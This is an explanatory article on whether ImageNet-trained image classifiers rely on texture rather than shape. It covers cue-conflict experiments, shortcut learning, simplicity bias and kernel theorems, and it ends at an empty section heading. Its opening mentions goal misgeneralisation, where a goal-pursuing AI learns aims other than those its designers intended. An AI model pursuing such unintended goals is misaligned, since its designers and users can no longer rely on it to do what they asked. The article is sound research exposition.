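# The gap between what neural networks are trained for and what they learn: the case of texture recognition

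## The training objective and the rule its designers want

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for it, such as "tabby cat" or "Indian elephant". Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Engineers collect many labelled photographs and let an algorithm adjust the network until it labels most of them correctly, rather than writing a description of each object into it. They hope the network will then recognise objects roughly as people do. But a network can also get the labels right in other ways, and since about 2018 researchers have debated how much standard networks rely on texture, the pattern of an object's surface. The debate also matters outside computer vision, because safety researchers worry that systems that pursue goals could show a similar gap between what their designers want and what they learn. They call this goal misgeneralisation.

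The best-known picture in the dispute shows a cat in elephant skin. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made it for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018, presented at a conference in 2019) using style transfer, an algorithm that keeps the layout of one image and gives it the surface of another. A ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, gave the composite a 63.9% probability of being an "Indian elephant", 26.4% an "indri" (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% a "black swan", which leaves about 0.1% for all other classes, including every kind of cat. The same network gave the original cat photograph 71.1% for "tabby cat". It gave a patch of elephant skin with no animal outline 81.4% for "Indian elephant", with indri and black swan in second and third place. The cat's outline therefore lowered the probability of "Indian elephant", but almost none of the difference went to cats.

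People who see such pictures mostly go by the shape and answer "cat". It is now less certain that the network went by texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the transferred surfaces also carried colour and fragments of shape.

### Training a classifier

A network starts out with random weights, the millions of adjustable numbers that determine how it turns pixels into an answer. Given a photograph, it computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one: $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. A loss function then measures how far those probabilities are from the label that people attached to the photograph. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which over $N$ photographs is

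$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ is its label, and $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability the network gave that label. This average penalty is the training objective.

If the plain cat photograph is labelled "tabby cat", a class to which the network gave 0.711, the penalty is $-\ln 0.711$, or about 0.34. If the label were "Siamese cat", to which the network gave only 0.033, the penalty would be about 3.41, ten times as large. For a training set of two photographs with these penalties, $L$ would be about 1.88. For each small batch of photographs, an optimiser works out which direction to change every weight to reduce the loss, then adjusts the weights slightly.

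The loss depends only on the probabilities the network assigns to the correct labels of the training photographs. Two networks that assign the same probabilities therefore have the same loss, even if one recognizes cats by their outlines and the other by their fur. The training photographs don't include cats with elephant skin, so the network's answer to such a picture doesn't affect the loss.

The ResNet-50 is a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters across the picture. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, wherever it occurs. The next layer applies filters to the first layer's output, so it responds to combinations of patterns over a somewhat larger patch, and so on through the layers. A deep CNN can therefore, in principle, respond to the outline of a whole animal. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte noted in Quanta Magazine's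 *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* that the architecture allows a network to combine local features into larger shapes, but ordinary training on standard images does not automatically make it do so.

### What the photographs contain

The intended rule, the dataset, the objective and the learned rule are distinct. The intended rule is the way the designers want the network to recognize objects. The dataset is a sample of photographs, with whatever regularities they happen to have. The objective scores one probability per photograph. The learned rule is the one the network ends up with, and it applies to every picture the network could be given, including kinds no one has tried.

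The networks in this dispute were trained on ImageNet. The full collection held about 14.2 million images in August 2014, but "trained on ImageNet" usually means trained on a smaller benchmark from 2012, according to the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues built the benchmark by querying image search engines with the name of each category, in several languages, and paying crowd workers to confirm that each candidate photograph contained the object, as they describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The benchmark has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, with 732 to 1,300 per class, plus 50,000 photographs for validation and 100,000 for testing. The stated purpose of the classification task is to test whether an algorithm can name the objects in a picture. The ResNet-50 that failed on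 the cat gets 76.1% of the validation photographs right on its first guess, according to Geirhos and colleagues.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes are not quite a representative sample of objects, since 120 of them are dog breeds, and some of the labels depend on texture. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) examines the class definitions, which come from WordNet, a database of English words. WordNet distinguishes two of the classes, tabby and tiger cat, by whether the coat is mottled or striped, so a network given only outlines would have to guess between them. Some of the photographs are also mislabelled. When Kisel and colleagues ran another model on the "tiger cat" training images, it labelled 23.8% of them as tigers, which they take as a fair estimate of how many are. A rule that fits this class has to cover both house cats and tigers,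 and stripes are common to both.

Texture is a usable signal in many other classes too. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024), a study of the textures that occur naturally in the validation photographs, found that many classes show only one texture across all their images. A decade earlier, Russakovsky and colleagues sorted the classes by how textured their objects are and took the best result of any competition entry for each class. After matching the groups for the size of the object in the picture, they found an accuracy of 90.5% on untextured objects such as punching bags and 94.6% on lightly textured ones such as horses. The gap held among natural and man-made objects separately. This result fits the idea that texture helps, but it compares different classes, so untextured objects may be harder for some other reason.

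### Why people expected shape

The expectation that a classifier should go by shape comes in large part from research on children. In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children an unfamiliar object, gave it a made-up name such as "dax", and asked which other objects were also daxes. By about the age of two, children tended to extend the name to objects of the same shape rather than the same material or size. Psychologists call this tendency the shape bias, and vision researchers later used the same name for a score on a test of their own. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, including Smith, reviewed thirty years of such experiments in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*. They admit that the first study was statistically weak by today's standards, but the effect has held up well since.

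However, the developmental evidence supports shape more firmly for cups than for cats. Smith, Jones and Landau (1996), in *Naming in young children*, report that children go by shape when the named object is solid and rigid, but also attend to texture and colour when it has eyes. Kucker and colleagues add that English-speaking three-year-olds extend the name of an animal-like object only to things that match it in several respects, including texture. The task also tests a child's first guess about a new word, which is quite different from recognising a familiar animal.

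Smith and colleagues found the preference for shape when children extended names but not when they judged which things were alike, which suggests a learned habit of attention tied to words. In *How Specific is the Shape Bias?*, Gil Diesendruck and Paul Bloom also found it when they asked three-year-olds to pick an object of the same kind, with no new name involved. They think children treat shape as a sign of what a thing is, which is closer to what the designers of a classifier have in mind.

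Many researchers thought that CNNs already worked this way, and Geirhos and colleagues collect the evidence that had persuaded them. In an influential 2015 review, Yann LeCun and others wrote that the middle layers of a CNN detect parts of familiar objects and the later layers combine those parts into objects. Visualisations of what activates the later layers often showed object parts. Jonas Kubilius and colleagues compared human and network judgements of shape in 2016 and concluded that CNNs "implicitly learn representations of shape that reflect human shape perception". Samuel Ritter and colleagues reported in 2017 that CNNs, like children, give more weight to shape than to colour.

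This evidence doesn't settle whether networks recognise objects by their overall shape. A part such as an eye or a wheel is much smaller than an outline, a network can represent shape without relying on it to label images, and a comparison of shape with colour doesn't test texture. Some of the confidence that networks use shape probably came from their accuracy alone. Wieland Brendel, one of the researchers behind the image of a cat with elephant skin, told Quanta Magazine that it is easy to assume networks solve a task the way people do and to forget that there are other ways.

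Researchers also define "shape" and "texture" differently. Geirhos and colleagues count as shape all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, not only its silhouette. They define texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place. By this definition, a picture packed with bottles is a texture, even though each bottle still has its contours. Burgert and colleagues divide shape into global shape, the overall outline, and local shape, the contours of parts. They define texture as repetitive pattern and fine surface detail, and treat colour as a separate cue. Kriegeskorte suggested to Quanta Magazine that texture is just "shape at a fine scale". If so, the border between texture and local shape is partly a convention, and moving it can change whether an experiment finds that networks "use texture".

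### Rules that fit the same data

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules, which are ways of assigning labels to pictures, into four nested sets. The largest set contains all possible rules, most of them worthless. The second contains the rules that fit the training set, including some that fail on any new picture because they depend on accidents of the training images. The third contains the rules that also pass an in-distribution test, which uses new pictures drawn in the same way as the training pictures. The smallest contains only the intended rule, which also works in out-of-distribution tests, where the pictures differ systematically from those in training. A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but fails where the intended rule would succeed.

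They illustrate this with the toy problem of telling stars from moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon was at the top left or bottom right. The rule "answer star if there is a white pixel" belongs only to the outermost set, since both kinds of picture contain white pixels. At least three rules fit the data perfectly, one based on shape, one on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and one on position. A small three-layer network learned the task and did very well on new pictures of the same sort. When the researchers then tested it on pictures in which position no longer matched the category, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to go by position.

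The network learned the position rule even though it is not especially simple. Stars and moons both appear in the left and right halves of the picture, and in the top and bottom halves, so the network had to use both coordinates together. Geirhos and colleagues note that a CNN could not have taken this shortcut because of its design. So when several rules fit the training data, which one a network learns depends partly on its design, along with how reliably each cue indicates the label (its predictivity) and how easily the network can extract it (its availability).

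A bigger in-distribution test would not have exposed the problem. If $f$ is the shape rule and $g$ is the position rule, then $f(x) = g(x)$ for every picture $x$ that the sampling procedure can produce, so the two rules make the same errors however many pictures are tested. Only a picture on which the rules disagree, such as a moon at the top right, can distinguish them, and the procedure never generates one. The choice of out-of-distribution test matters too. Testing on stars and moons of random size would rule out pixel counting but not the position rule.

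In both the training and validation photographs, cat shapes nearly always come with cat fur. The validation set is not strictly in-distribution. Its makers collected it up to three years after the training photographs, and Kisel and colleagues found that all its "canoes" are kayaks and that 34 of its 50 planetarium images show the same building in Buenos Aires. But these differences don't separate an animal's shape from its coat, so a network that scores 76.1% on the validation set could be relying heavily on either.

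The nested sets are also an idealisation because they place the intended rule among the rules that fit the labels, which assumes that the labels are right. Kisel and colleagues found that only one of the 50 validation photographs labelled "black-footed ferret" shows that species, and most of the rest show domestic ferrets. A classifier that identified every animal correctly would score 2% on that class, and training on labels with the same fault would penalise it for being correct.

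People decide what the intended rule is, and Geirhos and colleagues say that it is "in the eye of the beholder". For stars and moons, nearly everyone would choose shape. For photographs, people can say what they would call a given picture but mostly cannot write down how they decide, which is why engineers train networks on examples. In medicine, the designers may want a system that does better than people rather than one that decides as they do. Even within ImageNet, the intended rule has to use the coat to tell a tabby from a tiger cat, but has to go by shape when a picture shows a cat with elephant skin. Someone sorting confiscated hides would want that picture labelled "elephant".

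## Why low error does not settle which rule is learned

The training objective can't separate a texture rule from a shape rule that fits the photographs equally well, so something else must determine which one the network learns. A small change to the input can be enough. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on 1,000 noisy points from the curve $1.5x^5 + 2x$, with $x$ between 0 and 1. On that interval the curve $1.5x^4 + 2x$ is never more than about 0.12 away, roughly the size of the noise, but at $x = 2$ the two curves reach 52 and 28. The network also received a second input, $x^4$ in one run and $x^5$ in another, which added no information because the network already had $x$. Both networks fitted the training interval equally well. Between 1 and 2, the network given $x^5$ followed the true curve with a typical error of 0.24. The network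 given $x^4$ followed the other curve just as closely and missed the true curve by about 9.

### The data gap and the learning gap

A network can miss the intended rule because its data support another rule better, or because it fails to find the rule that its data support.

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cats and elephants. Texture points to the right animal in 95% of the pictures and shape in 90%, and within each class the two cues err independently. Now take a picture with elephant texture and a cat's shape. Among elephants, such a picture turns up with probability $0.95 \times 0.10 = 0.095$, because texture is right and shape is wrong. Among cats the probability is $0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.045$. Bayes' rule then gives

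$$P(\text{elephant}) = \frac{0.095}{0.095 + 0.045} \approx 0.68$$

A rule that assigns 68% probability to "elephant" here has the lowest possible expected cross-entropy on this collection. If texture is right only 85% of the time, the same calculation gives $0.085 / (0.085 + 0.135)$, or about 39%, so the best predictor gives "cat" the higher probability.

The *data gap* is the difference between the intended rule and the best predictor, the rule with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution. The *learning gap* is the difference between the best predictor and the learned rule. Suppose the designers want "cat" and a network answers "elephant". That answer alone does not show which gap caused it. In the collection with 95% texture, the best predictor also answers "elephant", so the designers need other data or another objective. In the collection with 85% texture, the best predictor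 answers "cat", so the fault lies in how the network learned.

The example is also an easier case than ImageNet, because 14% of the pictures in the first collection have conflicting cues, and their labels determine how to weigh one cue against the other. If a combination of cues never occurs in training, the training data don't define a best prediction for it.

### Two artificial cues

To measure the learning gap, one needs data for which the best predictor is known. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated such data from two hidden numbers per example, a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut feature $z_s$. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Within a class, each feature follows a bell curve with variance 1 and mean $y\mu_i$, so its sign usually matches the label. The predictivity of a feature is the probability that it does:

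$$\rho_i = P(\text{sign}(z_i) = y) = \Phi(\mu_i)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. A mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.90, and a mean of 1.04 gives 0.85.

The network receives $z_s$ and $z_c$ only in combined form, as a list of 100 numbers, $x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$, where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random vectors of length one. The factor $\alpha_i$, which Hermann and colleagues call amplification, scales a feature's contribution to the input without changing how predictive the feature is. They also vary availability by nesting, which means passing a feature through several layers of a random network before adding it to the input. The feature can then be recovered only by undoing those layers.

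The best predictor can undo any amplification, so its decisions don't depend on $\alpha$. It does use the shortcut to some extent, since a cue that is right 85% of the time carries information. With predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85 and the correlation of 0.6 that Hermann and colleagues chose, the best predictor gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. They therefore score a network by how far it departs from this optimum. They present it with $n = 900$ probes spread evenly over a grid of $z_s$ and $z_c$ values, record each decision $\hat{y}_i$ (coded 0 or 1), and compute

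$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\, \text{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\, \text{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right)$$

A network's reliance score is $+1$ if it uses only the shortcut, $-1$ if it uses only the core feature, and 0 if it uses both equally. Its shortcut bias is this score minus the best predictor's score.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks with eight layers relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.90, and the shortcut was amplified 64 times as strongly, the bias toward the shortcut was 0.53. On the same data, the bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger in networks with a nonlinear step between layers than in purely linear ones. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce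 the effect. When both features were equally amplified, networks relied more on the less deeply nested one.

### From numbers to pictures

An amplification of 64 doesn't correspond to anything obvious in a photograph, so Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, placed at random without overlap. The shortcut feature set the circle's colour, and the core feature set the square's. The number of pixels each object covered took the place of amplification, with the circle up to five times as large as the square. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, relied more on the circle as it grew. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied more on the circle even when it was less predictive than the square.

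This matters for texture because fur covers most of an animal, while its outline takes up only a thin strip of pixels. Hermann and colleagues have that analogy in mind, and other researchers have also reported effects of area in conflict images. But the circle and the square are both patches of colour, and neither object's outline indicates the class. The experiment therefore supports a claim about area, which applies to texture only to the extent that texture is easy to use because of its area.

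The Waterbirds dataset comes closer to a real task. Researchers made its images by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of land or water, and the network has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Hermann and colleagues held the predictivity of the bird at 0.99 and varied that of the background. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose sharply on images where bird and background agreed and fell sharply where they didn't. Both changes were far larger than they would be for the best predictor, so Hermann and colleagues concluded that the background must be more available than the bird.

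This argument would be weak on its own, since it attributes to availability whatever predictivity fails to explain. The comparison with the best predictor is also unfair, because a ResNet-18 trained on about 1,200 pictures may not be able to identify the bird with 99% reliability, and using the background could then improve its predictions. But Hermann and colleagues also changed the pictures directly. Accuracy on the conflicting pictures rose when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or turned the background grey. Blurring the background or adding noise to it also made the network rely more on the bird. The effects also appeared in a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet when only its last layer was trained on the new task.

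### The kernel theorems

Hermann and colleagues also explain mathematically why nonlinear networks favour the more available feature. Their explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, a function $k(x, x')$ that measures how much a training step on input $x'$ changes the network's output at input $x$. This function normally changes during training, but in the limit of infinitely wide layers it stays fixed, and training reduces to a well-understood form of regression.

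The network's prediction is a weighted sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are patterns over the inputs that the kernel reproduces up to a constant factor. Hermann and colleagues multiply the strength of each feature by a factor $b_i$, compute the new prediction, and take its normalised overlap with the old one. The sensitivity $\zeta_i$ to a feature is a derivative of this overlap with respect to $b_i$, evaluated at $b = 1$. They take higher and higher derivatives until the values for the two features differ.

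For a linear network they never differ. Its kernel has only one eigenfunction under these assumptions, so rescaling a feature changes only the size of the prediction, and the normalisation cancels that. Hermann and colleagues conclude that linear networks are unbiased with respect to availability. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, the first eight derivatives are equal as well. The ninth gives

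$$|\zeta_s| - |\zeta_c| = \frac{5670}{\|A\mu\|^{18}}\,(a_s a_c \mu_s \mu_c)^8\,(a_s^2\mu_s^2 - a_c^2\mu_c^2)$$

where $a_i$ is the amplification and $\|A\mu\|^2 = a_s^2\mu_s^2 + a_c^2\mu_c^2$. Everything outside the last bracket is positive. The network is therefore more sensitive to the shortcut whenever $a_s\mu_s > a_c\mu_c$, that is, when amplification times mean is larger for the shortcut than for the core feature.

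With a core predictivity of 0.90 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, the means are 1.28 and 1.04, so the model relies more on the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification is more than $1.28 / 1.04 \approx 1.24$ times that of the core feature. At ratios between 1 and 1.24, the shortcut is more available, but the core feature's greater predictivity outweighs this. If the two are equally predictive, the model relies more on the shortcut whenever its amplification is greater.

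The figure of 1.24 illustrates how the two quantities trade off, but one shouldn't expect to measure it in a real network. The derivation assumes infinite width and two layers, and it replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. A more serious problem is that it lets the spread of each class shrink to zero, while the conversion from means to predictivities assumes a variance of 1. If the variance is close to zero, both features predict the label almost perfectly, so their predictivities are no longer 0.90 and 0.85.

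Hermann and colleagues checked their approximations by simulation and found the same pattern with the exact kernel. But they used a standard deviation of 0.01 and class means no smaller than 0.1, so the classes in the simulation hardly overlapped either. The simulation justifies the quadratic kernel but does not show what happens when cues are often wrong.

### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) argues instead that training favours simple cues. It measures a cue's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as the cue allows. For the paper's simplest cue, negative examples lie to the left of a line and positive ones to the right, so a single cut separates them. For a more complex cue, called a 5-slab, the classes alternate in five bands, so a classifier needs four cuts.

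Shah and colleagues gave networks one simple cue and 49 complex ones, called 5-slabs, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the simple cue: scrambling it reduced performance to chance, while scrambling all the 5-slabs changed nothing. For a network with one hidden layer and a similar dataset, they proved that the weight on the simple cue ends up roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times the weight on the complex one, where $d$ is the number of inputs. They found the same preference in images that stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard architectures, including ResNet-50, relied entirely on the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

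Another of their experiments isolates the learning gap. They made the simple cue right only 95% of the time and left the complex cues, 7-slabs this time, perfect. The networks still relied on the simple cue and got about 95% of new examples right, although the same networks reached 100% when Shah and colleagues removed that cue. Most engineers would be satisfied with 95% accuracy, but the rule that produced it was neither the intended one nor the best available.

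Shah and colleagues conjecture that their result extends to ordinary datasets. They mention colour and texture as likely examples of simple but unreliable cues, but they don't measure how many cuts it takes to separate classes by texture.

### Starved gradients and wide margins

Simplicity bias describes which cue a network comes to rely on, and gradient starvation is a proposed explanation of how this happens. Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues introduced the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. With cross-entropy, the push that an example gives to the score of its correct class is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that class. At $p = 0.5$ the push is 0.5, and at $p = 0.99$ it is 0.01, fifty times smaller. Once the network can confidently classify most pictures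 by one cue, those pictures contribute almost nothing towards learning another.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this for two classes and two features in the fixed-kernel setting. When the features are coupled and one is stronger, increasing the strength of the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. They give the example of a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. Once a network has learned to follow the arrows, it has no error left from which to learn chess.

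The remedy Pezeshki and colleagues propose, spectral decoupling, penalises large output scores so that the network can't become so confident from one cue alone. They tested it on telling blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where very few of the blond people were men. Accuracy on blond men rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%. They also tested it on coloured digits, where ordinary training reached 91% accuracy on the training set but only 24% on a test set with the colours mostly reversed. The penalty raised test accuracy to 68%, although they tuned all the methods in this comparison on the test environment.

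The coloured digits are not a clear case of gradient starvation. Colour matched the label in 85% of the training pictures on average, while the digit's shape matched in only 75% because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. When colour and shape conflict, the best predictor gives the label indicated by colour a probability of about 65%, by the calculation used above for cats and elephants. Much of the failure on reversed colours is therefore due to a data gap and would remain without gradient starvation. Hermann and colleagues similarly object that the theorem's notion of a feature's strength mixes predictivity with availability.

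Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, gave a linear model one feature that always predicts the label and a shortcut, larger in magnitude, that usually does. The best predictor needs only the first feature, but ordinary training produced a model that used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the rest. Its training loss was about $10^{-9}$, so the optimiser had not failed to fit the training data.

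They explain this by the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training examples. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training continues after every example is on the right side, and in linear models the boundary gradually moves towards the one with the widest margin. A large-scale shortcut makes a wide margin easy to achieve.

This seems to conflict with the theorem that linear networks are unbiased, but the settings differ. Puli and colleagues use cross-entropy and allow memorisation, while the kernel analysis uses squared error and classes with almost no spread. Linearity alone evidently does not protect a model from shortcuts.

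### Corrections from 2026

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, go after the assumption of small spread, which they call "somewhat risky". They study a linear network trained with squared error on data that fall into clusters. When the centres of the clusters are at right angles to one another, the weight the trained network gives to the direction of cluster $k$ has size

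$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of the data in the cluster, $\mu_k$ is its centre and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. If $\sigma^2$ is zero, $\pi_k$ cancels and the size of a cluster makes no difference.

Suppose instead that a shortcut holds for 90% of the examples, so that each of two classes has a cluster with 45% of the data and another with 5%, all with centres of length 1. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the weights are 0.31 for the larger clusters and 0.048 for the smaller ones, a ratio of about 6.5. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the ratio is 1.2. So a linear network favours a shortcut that holds for most of the data, and an analysis that assumes tight clusters will miss this preference.

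Lim and colleagues also conclude that the drive for wide margins can't be the only cause of shortcut learning. A very strong penalty on output scores, like the one in spectral decoupling, pushes the solution towards the one that squared error would give, and squared error favours the large clusters too. The experiments of Hermann and colleagues, which used squared error throughout, support the same conclusion.

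Lim and colleagues also measured availability in a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on the celebrity photographs, as the alignment between a labelling and the main directions of the network's kernel. The shortcut labelling had higher availability than the true one. This is not very surprising, because they had chosen the shortcut labelling by inspecting the network's predictions.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a simpler linear model, in which the core feature is always right and the shortcut is right with probability $\alpha$. The shortcut dominates learning when $\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$, where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature in the input. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the shortcut must be more than about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature to dominate. The formula differs from that of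 Hermann and colleagues, but in both models a shortcut can make up for being less reliable by being stronger.

None of these conditions mentions the amount of training data, which is central to Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They model a network as an ideal compressor that picks the rule $p$ with the smallest total cost

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

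Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule needs compared with the true probabilities. As a made-up example, suppose a texture rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and needs 0.10 extra bits per label, while a shape rule takes 5,000 bits and needs 0.02 extra bits per label. The shape rule needs fewer bits in total when $0.08N$ exceeds 4,000, which means more than 50,000 pictures.

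On this account, the learning gap shrinks as data accumulate because the learner can adopt a more accurate rule. But the learner moves towards the best predictor, which need not be the intended rule. If the pictures contain complicated clues to where they were taken, and those clues help predict the label, a learner with enough data will use them and may then fail on pictures from a new place. Marty and colleagues tested this on digits that carried a simple colour cue and a set of watermarks that a network would have to memorise. Networks moved between the cues in the order the compression model predicts. More data of the same kind can therefore make a network either more or less robust.

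The optimiser also affects which rule a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, with a newer optimiser called Muon on images of digits that carry one extra, misleading pixel. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent did better because it concentrated on the digit, which was the dominant feature. When the pixel was bright, gradient descent concentrated on the pixel instead, and Muon, which learned both features at the same time, did better. A feature's availability therefore depends on the network and how it is trained, as well as on the image.

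### From the theorems to texture

In all of these results, the researchers defined the cues themselves. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because there was no rigorous general definition of a feature. Their own definition covers only networks with a single hidden layer. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that there is still no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. Applying the sign condition to a cat in elephant skin would require one number for the amplification of fur and another for the amplification of an outline, and the theorems give no method for calculating these from a photograph.

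Texture is probably highly available to a network because it covers a large area and can be detected within a small patch, as models restricted to small patches show. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, offer more direct evidence. They added a texture shortcut to a small version of ImageNet and trained two networks on it, one with deliberately little capacity. The small network classified 70% of the altered images correctly, against 88% for the large one, so even a network with very little capacity could learn the texture cue. On ordinary images, accuracy fell to 8.5% for the small network and 41% for the large one, which had evidently learned something besides the added texture. But the researchers designed that texture to be a shortcut, and natural fur may be harder to detect and less reliable.

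Simplicity may be the wrong explanation. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) raises the possibility that networks favour the patterns that occur most often in their training data, and that simple patterns happen to be common because of nature or the way people collect data. Texture repeats across an object's surface, while an outline occurs once, so this explanation would fit a texture preference about as well as the others. Distinguishing between these explanations would require training data in which simple patterns are rare.

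The theorems also don't cover the networks in the dispute. A ResNet-50 has dozens of layers of finite width, learns its own features during training, and separates 1,000 classes. The controlled experiments, particularly those with birds and stacked digits, make a learning gap in such a network plausible, but they don't establish that its response to elephant skin is an example. Establishing that would require knowing how well texture and shape each predict ImageNet's labels, and how the best predictor should treat a combination of the two that the photographs almost never contain.

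## Testing networks and people on images whose shape and texture disagree

ImageNet's photographs almost never show one animal's shape with another's coat, so researchers have to make such images to test how networks treat them. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 and gave the same set to four networks and ten people. They tested the common view that CNNs go by shape, which they call the shape hypothesis, against a texture hypothesis, that textures matter more to a CNN than the overall shapes of objects. Some scattered evidence already supported the texture hypothesis, since networks could still classify pictures with a thoroughly scrambled layout and did badly on sketches.

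### How style transfer mixes two pictures

*Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2016) introduced the algorithm behind these pictures. It uses a CNN already trained to recognise objects. Let $F_{ik}$ be the response of filter $i$ in a given layer at position $k$. To preserve the content of a photograph, the algorithm searches for a new picture whose responses in one of the higher layers nearly match the photograph's at every position. The content loss is half the sum of the squared differences between the two pictures' values of $F_{ik}$.

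For style, the algorithm discards the positions. It computes a table called the Gram matrix, with one entry for each pair of filters:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

An entry in the Gram matrix is large if two filters respond strongly at the same places. Suppose one filter responds to wrinkles and another to grey, and a picture has only four positions. If both filters respond (1, 0, 1, 0), the entry is 2. It stays 2 if the four positions are rearranged, as long as wrinkles and grey move together. If the responses are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), the entry is 0. The Gram matrix records that elephant skin is grey where it is wrinkled, but not where on the animal the wrinkles are. The style loss compares the new picture's Gram matrices with those of the style picture over several layers.

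The algorithm then minimises a weighted sum, $\alpha L_{\text{content}} + \beta L_{\text{style}}$. It starts from random noise, computes how each pixel affects the sum, and adjusts the pixels step by step. This resembles training a network, except that the algorithm changes the pixels instead of the weights.

Usually no picture satisfies both demands perfectly, and Gatys and colleagues say that content and style can't be completely separated. The ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ determines how much of each survives. With a heavy weight on style, hardly any of the photograph remains visible. Including higher layers in the style loss also preserves larger pieces of local structure, so a "texture" made from a crowd of clocks can contain parts of clock faces. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also point out that the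 algorithm relies on the features of a CNN trained on ImageNet, so the test pictures are not independent of the kind of network they are used to test.

### From 208 source pictures to 1,280 conflicts

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories. Five categories are animals (cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants) and eleven are man-made objects, such as cars, clocks and knives. The researchers also collected 48 texture pictures, three per category. For animals, these were typically patches of skin or fur that filled the frame. A bottle or a clock has no comparable surface pattern, so for man-made objects they mostly used pictures filled with copies of the object.

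The two collections allow $160 \times 48 = 7{,}680$ combinations, too many for one person to label in a session. The researchers made five pictures for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, for a total of $16 \times 16 \times 5 = 1{,}280$. In 80 of these, shape and texture belong to the same category, as when a bicycle gets a bicycle texture. They left those out of the analysis, which leaves 1,200 pictures whose shape and texture disagree.

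The researchers kept only source pictures that all four networks classified correctly. Otherwise, a network might have ignored the elephant skin on a cat because it couldn't recognise that patch of skin even on its own. The networks' near-perfect scores on the unmixed sources are therefore a result of the selection. The selection doesn't guarantee that either cue remains recognisable after mixing.

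### Putting people and networks on the same footing

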